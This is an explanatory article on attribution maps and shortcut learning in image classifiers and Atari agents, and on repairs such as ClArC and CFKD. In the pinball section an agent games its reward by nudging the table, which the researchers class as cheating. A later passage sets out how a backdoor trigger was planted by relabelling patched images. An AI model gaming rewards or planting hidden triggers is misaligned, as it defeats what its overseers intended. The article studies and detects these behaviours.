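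The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had shrunk each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square with padding, made by repeating the pixels at the photograph's edge. Most photographs are wider than they are tall, so the padding usually went at the top and bottom. In photographs of flying aeroplanes, it was usually plain blue.

The network's eigenvalues for aeroplanes had several large gaps. One small cluster contained heatmaps with strong relevance along the top and bottom borders. The network was treating the plain strips there as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had previously inspected the heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand and missed this.

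The pattern is easy to miss on a single map, because a bright border looks like noise and sky is expected around an aeroplane. It becomes suspicious only when it recurs in the same place on many maps. An attentive person could have spotted the tag in the original photographs, but not the padding, which the researchers created when they prepared the images.

They tested the suspicion by making the photographs square in other ways:

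- Random noise in the padded area lowered the aeroplane score the most, and removed the relevance from the border.
- Cropping, mirrored image content and padding in a random plain colour also lowered the score.
- Sky-blue padding lowered it much less, and raised it slightly in the two examples they printed.

They then ran the test on photographs without aeroplanes. Adding a plain, sky-like colour raised the aeroplane score, and raised it more for the roughly 3,800 wide photographs, which had padding above and below, than for the about 900 upright ones, which had padding at the sides. The cue raised the score even though the object was absent, as it did when the tag was pasted onto the car.

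The fault was still milder than the horse classifier's. Most of the network's relevance for aeroplanes fell on the aeroplanes, and the researchers concluded that it did not mainly depend on the padding to recognise them. But they warned that a camera pointed at an empty sky might produce many false alarms.

SpRAy's automatic step is also fallible. The Fisher vector classifier relied on plain background in the upper part of aeroplane photographs. The researchers noticed this mainly from a t-SNE plot, which places similar maps near each other in two dimensions. The eigenvalues indicated it much less clearly.

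### Pinball and Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to networks that learn to play Atari games by trial and error, collecting as many points as they can. At each step, the network receives the last four frames and estimates the long-term score for each available action. The program, called an agent, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but one time in ten it acts at random.

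In Video Pinball, the agent played better than people, but its relevance maps showed no relevance on the flippers, the two paddles that keep the ball from falling out at the bottom. The agent never used them and steered the ball entirely by nudging the table, staying just below the level of nudging that the game penalises.

The maps also showed the agent's plan. Relevance was concentrated first on the ball and a pipe at the top right, then on icons at the bottom of the screen that count how often the ball has passed through the pipe. After the fourth pass, which earns an extra ball, relevance shifted from the icons to a pipe at the top left, and the agent then bounced the ball through that pipe for as long as it could. The clusters SpRAy found in about 95 seconds of play matched these phases.

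A record of the agent's button presses could also have shown that it never used the flippers. The maps also showed that it paid no attention to them, and they linked its movements to particular targets. The researchers argue that reaching these conclusions from the screen alone would have required watching many more games.

Unlike the horse classifier, the pinball agent was not relying on a spurious cue, because the pipes do give points. It did what its training rewarded, but the reward did not capture what people mean by playing pinball. Lapuschkin and colleagues still list its behaviour as one that people would call cheating. Their appendix groups the horse classifier with another game-playing agent, which circled in a lagoon to hit the same three targets repeatedly, and describes such cases as AI safety problems.

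In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces around above it and destroys many bricks. To find out when this strategy emerged, the researchers trained six networks and saved each one 200 times during training. They then computed relevance maps for all the saved versions on the same game frames and measured

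$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on object}}{\text{relevance in frame}} \cdot \frac{\text{area of frame}}{\text{area of object}}$$

An object with $r = 1$ receives relevance in proportion to its size. The ball's share rose first, before the networks could play, and the paddle's rose a little later. The tunnel began to gain relevance after roughly 40 to 50 of the 200 training stages and levelled off around the 80th. A network with one layer fewer never reached this last step. It followed the ball with the paddle but returned it only three times in four.

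Gradient maps did not show the change. They highlighted the area around the ball, where moving the ball would have altered the score, and gave the tunnel no weight at any stage. This illustrates the difference between sensitivity and attribution.

The fully trained agent could get stuck, even though its tunnelling looks like foresight. If it lost a ball late in the game while the paddle was off-centre, it kept pressing "right" against the edge of the screen and did not launch the next ball. Only a random action could restart the game. The researchers suggest that the agent had seen too few nearly cleared walls during training.

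### Who decides what counts as a fault?

SpRAy sorts a classifier's maps into numbered groups automatically, but a person has to open the photographs to discover that those in one group share a tag and those in another share hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction", which is true only of the clustering.

Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, repeat the horse analysis in more detail, using newer software that displays the clusters on an interactive plot. The user tries several ways of drawing the maps and picks the most informative. On the plot, the maps for birds form one even cloud, while those for horses have a few small groups off to the side. The user opens some images from one of these groups and notices the copyright notice. The two studies share three authors, so the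 result shows that the procedure still works with current tools but is not an independent confirmation.

Small, isolated groups are a sensible place to start, because they may reflect a shortcut that works for only a few images. But a group might also be isolated for a legitimate reason, such as a difference between horses seen from the front and from the side. A single large group doesn't prove that a classifier is sound, since it could be using the same bad cue everywhere.

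Even after a cue has been identified, people can disagree about whether a classifier should use it. Nobody would defend the copyright tag, but the rails under a train are a harder case. In the 2015 comparison, Bach and colleagues considered it sensible that the Fisher vector classifier used rails to recognise trains. Bernstein Network's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), a press release about the follow-up study, showed a similar map and stressed that the decision rested on the rails and not on the train. The maps cannot settle whether that is a fault, because rails are good evidence for sorting holiday photographs but poor evidence for detecting whether a train is coming.

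In the two games, tunnelling and nudging likewise raised the score within the rules of the software. The researchers call tunnelling strategic, partly because good human players do it too. They call nudging a kind of cheating, because it would fail on a real machine and isn't how people expect the game to be played, though they consider it perfectly acceptable in an Atari game.

Once someone judges a cue illegitimate, they can use that finding to change the training data. In SUTD's *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?*, a university news release, co-author Alexander Binder proposes using explanations to remove misleading artefacts from a dataset and to choose which new examples people should label.

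## What has the method found since, and can the faults be repaired?

The horse photographs came from a collection with 20 categories, so researchers could compare each category's eigenvalues themselves. ImageNet has 1,000 categories and more than a million photographs. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) ran SpRAy on ImageNet by first having software rank the categories, then inspecting the highest-scoring ones. A category scores high when its clusters of relevance maps are compact and far apart.

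### Watermarks, mannequins and plasters

They examined VGG-16, a popular image classifier, and found many suspicious clusters. In one, pictures of garbage trucks had the same watermark in the corner. Pictures of cartons had two watermarks, one of them in Chinese characters across the middle. Many laptop pictures showed the same computer-drawn lid from the same angle. For stoles, a kind of shawl, relevance fell on the heads of shop mannequins, and for swimming trunks it fell on men's upper bodies.

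The swimming trunks example also shows why a person still has to inspect the results. The most clearly separated cluster contained ordinary pictures of trunks, and the cluster of upper bodies ranked third out of 32. The researchers checked the ranking of categories against their own judgement for the 20 highest-scoring categories, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, the score was a good guide to which categories had a suspicious cue. Elsewhere it did about as well as chance, and a few of the lowest-scoring categories had suspicious cues too.

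They also tested SpRAy on cues they had planted. For each digit from 0 to 9, they trained a network on handwritten digits after colouring 20% of the examples of that digit. SpRAy separated the coloured examples from the white ones for six of the ten networks. It gave no sign of a problem in the network trained with coloured 8s, although that network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8.

Naturally occurring cues may be harder to detect than sabotage. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in one training set. In another, they put the patch on 10% of all pictures and relabelled those as aeroplanes, creating a backdoor, a hidden trigger for a chosen answer. An existing method that searches a network's internal activations for outliers identified the backdoor pictures perfectly, but did no better than guessing on the first set. The patch is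 the only clue that fits the label on a mislabelled ship, whereas a real aeroplane has others.

To see how much the ImageNet cues mattered, the researchers pasted them into every validation picture from 100 categories. Accuracy collapsed with the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle and fell clearly with the Chinese characters. The garbage truck watermark had little effect, even though it was bright on the relevance maps. So a cue can receive high relevance in some pictures without having much influence overall. This test measures how much accuracy falls when every picture contains a cue, not how much of the network's original score came from that cue.

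ISIC 2019 is a collection of photographs of skin lesions. Colourful sticking plasters appear next to the lesion in only one category, a benign mole called a melanocytic nevus, so a network that associates plasters with harmless moles could miss a cancer. Anders and colleagues trained a network that classified 82.15% of the test images correctly. They simulated the plaster by shifting the network's internal activations in the direction they had estimated for plasters. In a late layer, this lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of the harmless mole from 0.51 to 0.94. The simulated signal may be stronger than a real plaster's, so these numbers don't show how many cancers the network would miss.

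### Chest X-rays

Medical images offer many such cues, because hospitals use different equipment and treat different patients. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* by Delzer and Bender (2026) recounts the case of a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so recognising the hospital helped it guess the diagnosis.

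Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 detector under conditions like those early in the pandemic, when few X-rays of patients with the disease were available. They combined 2,597 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), taken between 1992 and 2015, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub. All 342 COVID-19 images came from GitHub, so a detector could classify most images correctly by telling the two collections apart.

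The detector was a simple classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned from medical images and their captions rather than from diagnoses. Its accuracy, averaged over images with and without COVID-19, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it gave a false alarm for 40% of the GitHub images without COVID-19. The test set had only 25 such images, so the 40% figure is imprecise, but the overall score would not have revealed the problem.

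### Faults that other models inherit

PubMedCLIP is a foundation model, a general model on which developers build others for particular tasks. It converts each image into a list of numbers, and the classifier sees only this list. Two images count as similar if multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products gives a high total. To explain such a total, Kauffmann and colleagues used an extension of LRP called BiLRP. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$th number in the list for image $x$, then

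$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that the software multiplies the relevance of every part of one image by the relevance of every part of the other, which gives each pair of parts a score. These scores exposed the model's reliance on text printed on the COVID-19 X-rays. PubMedCLIP had learned to represent text before anybody trained a COVID-19 detector on it, so any other classifier built on it could inherit the same weakness.

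The researchers found similar faults in three general-purpose models. CLIP learned by matching pictures with accompanying text from the internet, which rewards it for reading any words in a picture. When the researchers added a logo to every picture of a truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. A comparable classifier trained entirely on labelled pictures fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. The other two models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, learned by matching altered crops of the same picture. In photographs of people with fish, the person is often in the centre, and a model can match the crops from the person alone. On fish pictures that all contained people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins.

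Their last case concerns factory inspection, where a simple model flags a product as defective if its photograph differs too much from photographs of good products. Relevance maps showed that the model relied partly on fine-grained noise in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out this noise, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

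Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such faults come less from the data than from how the models learn. The contrast between CLIP and the other two supports this, but CLIP also learned from different pictures, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes.

### Removing a cue by its direction

One repair is to delete every affected picture and train again, but this takes a lot of computation and loses whatever the pictures taught the network about real trucks or moles. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced, keeps the pictures and tries to make the network insensitive to the cue.

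It first needs two groups of pictures from the same category, some with the cue and some without. SpRAy's clusters can supply them. At a chosen layer, each picture corresponds to a list of activations, which we can imagine as a point in space. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of points, and the direction $v$ in which it separates them represents the cue. ClArC then changes the activations $x$ of a picture as follows:

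$$h(x) = x + (v \cdot z - v \cdot x)\,v$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is a reference point. The formula moves $x$ along $v$ until $x$ and $z$ have the same component in that direction, and leaves the part of $x$ perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.

In a hypothetical layer with two units, one for the horse and one for the tag, a photograph with a tag has activations (4, 9). The average photograph without a tag has (5, 1), which serves as $z$. If ClArC finds the right direction, (0, 1), the activations become (4, 1), which removes the tag signal and leaves the horse signal intact. If the estimated direction is instead (0.6, 0.8), a mixture of tag and horse, they become (0.52, 4.36), which removes most of the horse signal and leaves nearly half of the tag signal.

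ClArC has two versions. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) uses the average clean picture as $z$ and adds the formula to the network as an extra layer, without further training. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) uses the average picture with the cue as $z$. During further training, it adds the cue to pictures from all categories at random, so that the cue stops being evidence for any one category. A-ClArC lets the network learn to rely on better features, while P-ClArC only suppresses the cue.

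When the researchers pasted the jigsaw pattern into every picture, A-ClArC brought accuracy back to about 50%. It also helped clearly with the Chinese characters and slightly with the mannequin heads, but made little difference for cues that had hardly affected the network. Simple cues such as a border were easiest to remove near the input, and complex ones such as mannequin heads in deeper layers.

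The projection worked less well on photographs of faces. A network that classified them as male or female was right 94% of the time, but it used shirt collars as evidence for "male". Few of the women in the collection wore collars, so the researchers had to estimate the collar direction from pictures of men. The estimate also included features that went with collars, such as visible ears. In women's pictures, the collar sometimes gained relevance after the repair, and in one the network had apparently mistaken a pearl necklace for a collar. When applied in a late layer, the projection corrected 8.4% of the network's wrong classifications of men and introduced errors in 0.4% of the right ones. For women the figures were 3.1% and 0.9%. Overall accuracy fell because the network had been right far more often than wrong.

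### Pruning and counterexamples

ClArC requires someone to identify the cue first. In a 2024 paper, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon proposed pruning Clever Hans strategies pre-emptively, by weakening the parts of the network that play no role in examples a person has checked. This would remove a watermark detector that is inactive on the checked pictures, even if nobody knew it existed. It could also remove a legitimate skill that the checked examples happen not to need.

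Kauffmann and colleagues pruned after diagnosis. They removed the units in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, and the truck classifier's accuracy with the added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. In the factory model, the new shrinking method had lowered the F1 score, which penalises both missed defects and false alarms, from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring the photographs before the model received them raised it to 0.93. They argue for repairing the foundation model because developers would otherwise have to repair every classifier built on it. But a feature can be a nuisance for one task and essential for another. A version of CLIP that ignores text might be better at recognising trucks and worse at sorting photographs of street signs.

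Another approach creates the examples that the training data lacks. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to change a picture just enough to alter the network's answer. A teacher then judges the result. If a person in a photograph now smiles, the change from "not smiling" to "smiling" was justified. If only a watermark has changed, the network was wrong to change its answer, and the new picture goes into the training set with its original label as a counterexample. CFKD can therefore help even when the original data contains no picture that breaks the link between the cue and the category.

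### Which repairs worked with little data?

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repairs under difficult conditions. They used five image collections:

- artificial squares, in which the brightness of the background was the cue
- faces labelled as smiling or not, with a watermark whose opacity was the cue
- faces labelled as blond or not, with the person's gender as the cue
- tissue slides with and without cancer from two hospitals, with the colour of the slide as the cue
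- ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with their size as the cue

For the first four, they made two versions with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the category in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, the cue was rare in one category and appeared in half the images of the other. Each rare combination of cue and category had 8 images for training and 2 for validation (choosing settings). The follicle images kept their natural imbalance. On the symmetric tissue slides, the unrepaired network classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but only 55.3% of a balanced test set.

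One of the four other methods was P-ClArC, this time with some further training. RR-ClArC, a later variant, penalises the network during training for reacting to the cue's direction. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each combination of category and cue. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations it does worst on. The table shows the average accuracy over the four combinations when the researchers supplied the correct labels for the cue.

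| Test | Before repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
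| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean of all nine versions | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine versions, but it had the advantage of a teacher network that the researchers had trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert. For each collection, a real expert would have to judge four altered copies of each of 1,000 pictures, which may take longer than labelling the cue in the originals. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. DFR was at a disadvantage because its developers recommend retraining on fresh images, but for most collections it had to reuse 32 training images. The network usually classified these correctly already, so it had little to learn from them.

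Every method except CFKD needs labels for the cue, which earlier studies usually assumed were available. Delzer and Bender repeated the test with labels from SpRAy, which was harder than the horse case might suggest. The labels were almost perfect for the squares, but they got no usable labels for four of the nine versions, including both with blond hair. In the symmetric smiling collection, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the opaque-watermark group, and only 20% of them belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually had to draw the clusters by hand on an interactive plot.

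With SpRAy's labels, P-ClArC still improved all five remaining versions, though by only about one point on the tissue slides. RR-ClArC was less reliable, and on the follicles it reached 68.8%, compared with 72.5% for the unrepaired network. This was partly because the settings were hard to choose. When a rare group has only two validation images, one lucky answer raises that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over the four groups by 12.5. For RR-ClArC on the follicles, choosing settings by validation score was little better than choosing at random.

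### How can developers tell that a repair worked?

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a repair worked. A successful repair may lower the score if the test images also contain the cue, but a repair that damages the network lowers it too. Either could explain the fall in accuracy on the face photographs.

Anders and colleagues relied on two other checks. They compared relevance maps before and after the repair, and they simulated the cue inside the network to see whether it still changed the answer. In the skin-lesion network, simulated plasters in a middle layer lowered the probability of the correct diagnosis to 0.30, and P-ClArC restored it to 0.96. But P-ClArC removes the same direction that the simulation adds, so the recovery shows only that the arithmetic works. Evidence that the direction represents plasters has to come from the maps. The maps supported this for the plasters,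 but they gave no such support for a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas, where the repair failed to remove the pattern's relevance. Maps can also mislead. The researchers cite work showing that a model can be altered so that its maps change arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same.

The most direct evidence comes from testing on new images in which the cue is no longer correlated with the category, with enough examples of every combination of the two. The smiling test set had 4,850 faces per combination. Such a test can also reveal a drop in accuracy on one combination when the average holds steady or rises. On the symmetric blond collection, DFR raised average accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1%, but accuracy on the worst combination fell from 38.2% to 35.8%. On the asymmetric tissue slides, CFKD left the average at 75.4% but lowered accuracy on the worst combination from 42.1% to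 36.2%.

Few developers have such test sets. A hospital with thousands of images of every combination could train on them and would hardly need a repair. The test also covers only the cue its designers had in mind. On the symmetric tissue slides, SpRAy kept grouping images by a black bar that covered part of some of them, instead of by colour. Delzer and Bender treated this as a distraction, but in their data the bar appeared only on healthy tissue, so it was also a spurious cue. They had no labels for the bar, so nobody can tell from their scores whether the repaired networks still relied on it.

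## Do attribution maps show what a model has learned?

Researchers have judged many relevance maps, also called saliency maps, by looking at whether the highlighted parts made sense. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether a sensible-looking map depends on the trained model at all. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased.

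### Erasing what the network learned

For the first check, the researchers took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output to the input. At each stage, they compared the maps with the originals.

The second check used networks trained on small pictures of digits and clothes with shuffled labels, until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

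The plain gradient passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer and produces a coarse map. Guided backpropagation failed. It works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, and its map of a bird stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM and guided backpropagation together, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. A person who sees the outline of a bird on a map may therefore conclude that the network recognises birds by their outline, even though the outline comes only from the photograph.

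The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were less clear. The bird remained visible on their maps after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores became random almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. This mixed up evidence for the bird and evidence against it, which a viewer could easily miss. The bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the input. Black pixels therefore score zero, as in the Atari games, and a white digit on a black background always stands out. The epsilon rule of LRP approximates the same product, so this finding is relevant to LRP too.

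### The reply from the developers of LRP

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied that the first check is a poor way to rank methods. Five of the six authors had helped to introduce LRP, so they had a stake in the matter. They first showed that two kinds of test conflict. Guided backpropagation and LRP did badly when the researchers randomised the network. But blurring the 30 patches that a map rated highest in each photograph lowered the network's confidence much more for maps from these two methods than for maps from the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

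Part of the conflict comes from the way the check measures change. It often uses the structural similarity index, which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch. For each patch, the index multiplies a term for how well the averages agree by a second term:

$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A, B) + c}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + c}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance of each patch, and $c$ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance and the index are both about zero. The check counts low similarity as success, so a method that ignored the network and produced random noise would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their good score on this check.

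Randomising the top of a network also leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever the weights above them are. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Units with large activations also tend to keep their influence. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing more, according to the paper's formula. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy values past a layer. In an experiment on such a network, randomising one layer left the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should have remained similar too.

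Binder and colleagues also object to taking absolute values, and cite a note by Sundararajan and Taly in which Integrated Gradients passes when the comparison keeps the signs. The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained models to name one of them. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed this modified check.

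Binder and colleagues don't defend every attribution method. They accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes, and that the check can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map. But they reject using the check to rank the methods that pass it.

### Faithfulness is hard to measure

Attribution maps are meant to be faithful, meaning that they should show what actually drives the model's output. The usual test is to change the parts of an image that a map rates highest and measure how much the output changes. This intervention is imperfect because it produces images unlike any the network was trained on, and because the result depends on whether the tester blurs the patches, blacks them out or fills them with noise.

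Different versions of the faithfulness test can give conflicting results. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained one network to recognise three types of brain tumour in scans, and a second with an added reward for maps that stayed consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. The reward seemed to improve the maps, as the brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans instead of 27%. But the faithfulness results were mixed. The second network did better when the researchers restored the most relevant pixels first (0.78 against 0.73), worse when they deleted them first (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better), and the same on a third test.

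Both networks were more than 94% accurate on pituitary tumours, yet the brightest point of the attribution map fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this collection can be guessed from parts of the scan outside the tumour. When a map misses the tumour, we therefore can't tell from the map alone whether it misrepresents a sound network or accurately represents a Clever Hans predictor.

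### Cats, dogs and a watermark

None of these tests used a model with a known spurious cue and compared it with models that had no reason to rely on that cue. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with a watermark, because they doubted the usual reading of the horse classifier. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and as many of dogs, and made three versions of the collection:

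- In the informative version, a pale, translucent logo with text appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- In the uninformative version, it appeared on half of each.
- In the third version, it did not appear at all.

They split each collection into training and test photographs in five ways, trained five networks on each split, and tested the networks on all three versions. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Guessing gives 0.5.

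| Training photographs | Tested on informative mark | Tested on uninformative mark | Tested without mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative mark | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative mark | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No mark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark. They scored highest of all while it was associated with dogs, and fell to 0.79 when it no longer was. The networks in the second row had learned to work with or without it.

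If relevance maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should be much brighter on the maps of the first group. To measure this, Clark and colleagues computed maps for test photographs with and without the mark and calculated

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average relevance per pixel in the watermark area}}{\text{average relevance per pixel in the whole image}}$$

They ignored the signs of the scores. A value of 2 means that a pixel in the watermark area received twice as much relevance as an average pixel. These are the averages for cat photographs that carried the mark:

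| Method | Trained on informative mark | Trained on uninformative mark | Trained without mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule (2 and −1) | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Deconvolution is an older method related to guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP is related to Integrated Gradients. With every method, the watermark was bright for all three groups of networks and brightest for those trained without watermarks. An edge detector, which uses no network, gave 1.79. On the same photographs without the watermark, the values were close to 1.

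The presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (the epsilon rule) of the variation in these scores, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3%. The results were similar when the watermark appeared in a different place on each photograph. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect salience, or how strongly something stands out in the picture, and are "largely independent of the actual model".

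### Inputs that help without being evidence

The researchers had also considered that the watermark in the second group might be bright because it was a suppressor variable, an input that carries no information about the right answer but helps the model remove noise from another input that does.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example. Let $z$ be the right answer, 1 for one category and −1 for the other, and let $\eta$ be random noise. The model receives

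$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The second input, $x_2$, is pure noise, so a model that saw only $x_2$ could do no better than guess. But a model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ is always right, because the noise cancels. If $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, the model receives $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$ and outputs 1.

Gradient times input assigns 4 to the first input and −3 to the second. Removing $x_2$ would ruin a perfect model, so it would be a mistake to read the second score as a sign of a spurious cue. The usual faithfulness test is misleading in the same way, because deleting $x_2$ changes the output from 1 to 4. In the photographs, a watermark over a dog's ear could act like $x_2$, since a good model might use the visible shape of the mark to subtract it from the ear.

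Some methods avoid the problem by using the data as well as the model. One, called Pattern, measures how each input varies with the model's output over many examples. In this case it gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

Whether it is wrong for a map to credit $x_2$ depends on what an attribution should report. Wilming and colleagues call an input important only if it is statistically associated with the right answer, and by that definition the maps are wrong. LRP and gradient times input divide up the model's output among its inputs, and $x_2$ does affect that output. A spurious cue affects the output and is associated with the right answer in the training data, so developers debugging a model need to know both things about an input.

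Suppression does not explain the main result of the watermark study, though. If it did, the watermark would be brighter in the attribution maps for networks trained with the uninformative watermark than for networks trained without one, but it was dimmer.

### The same picture with the numbers reversed

To find out what kind of salience matters, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, storing black as 1 and full brightness as 0 instead of the usual 0 and 1. This changes the numbers but not the picture. New networks trained on the reversed numbers did about as well as the old ones, and the performance of those trained with the informative mark again fell from 0.92 to 0.78 when the mark became uninformative.

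Many of the maps changed, however. With the epsilon rule and Gradient SHAP, the watermark area now received less relevance when the mark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the two groups trained on images with the mark. With the alpha-beta rule and deconvolution, the mark still raised the area's relevance. A developer using the epsilon rule could therefore see a bright watermark in the map of one network and a dim one in the map of another, even though both rely on the mark in the same way, depending on how the software stores white.

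This is expected of methods that behave like gradient times input, because they multiply by the pixel values. A pale watermark has large pixel values under the usual encoding and small ones under the reversed encoding.

In a separate study using pictures of animals and vehicles, the researchers found a similar pattern with brightness as the cue. Every method except deconvolution assigned more relevance to the lightness values in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

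### How far does the result reach?

The study shows that a bright watermark on a map is weak evidence that a network learned to rely on watermarks. It is less convincing evidence that maps are independent of the model. The networks trained without a mark gave clearly different values from the other two groups, and training explained between 8% and 31% of the variation across all three groups. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that what a model learned still has some effect on its maps.

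The relevance in the third group may also be correct. Those networks scored 0.90 on clean photographs, 0.87 when half of each category carried a watermark, and 0.85 when it was mostly the dogs that did. The watermark therefore changed their outputs, probably towards "cat", although nothing in training had taught them to use it. A faithful map should highlight the watermark because it affected the output, so the map can't be read as a record of what the network learned.

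The measure also loses information because it ignores the signs of the relevances. Suppose four pixels in the watermark have relevances of 5, 5, 5 and 5 in one network, and 5, −5, 5 and −5 in another. The mark contributed 20 points to the first network's answer and nothing overall to the second's, but the measure treats both areas as equally relevant. The 2 to 3% is also a share of the variation over marked and unmarked photographs together, and training had little to change in the unmarked ones. The alpha-beta rule separated the first two groups somewhat, with 2.11 against 1.77 for cats and 1.94 against 1.62 for dogs. But a value like 2 would not work as a threshold, because the networks that had never seen the mark scored around 3.

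All the networks were small and of one type, and the researchers used default settings for most methods. They say they did this to stay close to common practice. They did not repeat the original case, in which the model that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. The tag was bright on that classifier's map but not on the neural network's map of the same photograph. The two models differed in other ways too, but if salience alone had determined the maps, the tag should have been bright on both.

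Lapuschkin and colleagues did not rely on the map alone. They also cut the tag out of one picture and pasted it into another. The watermark study does not challenge those edits, and the LRP group does not seem to have published a reply to the study.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, argue that explainable AI in its current form is "unfit to provide quality control" for machine learning. Haufe, Clark and Wilming also wrote the watermark study. Tests in which the researchers knew the right answer support their concern. In a benchmark of artificial images, Clark et al. (2024), in *XAI-TRIS*, found that popular methods often did no better than random maps or edge detectors.

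### What a map can support

A bright area on a map gives a developer a reason to test that area, but it doesn't establish that the model relies on it in general or learned to do so. On ImageNet, for example, Anders and colleagues found that the garbage truck watermark was bright on the maps but had little effect on accuracy. A dark area doesn't rule out that the model uses a cue, as the reversed colour code shows.

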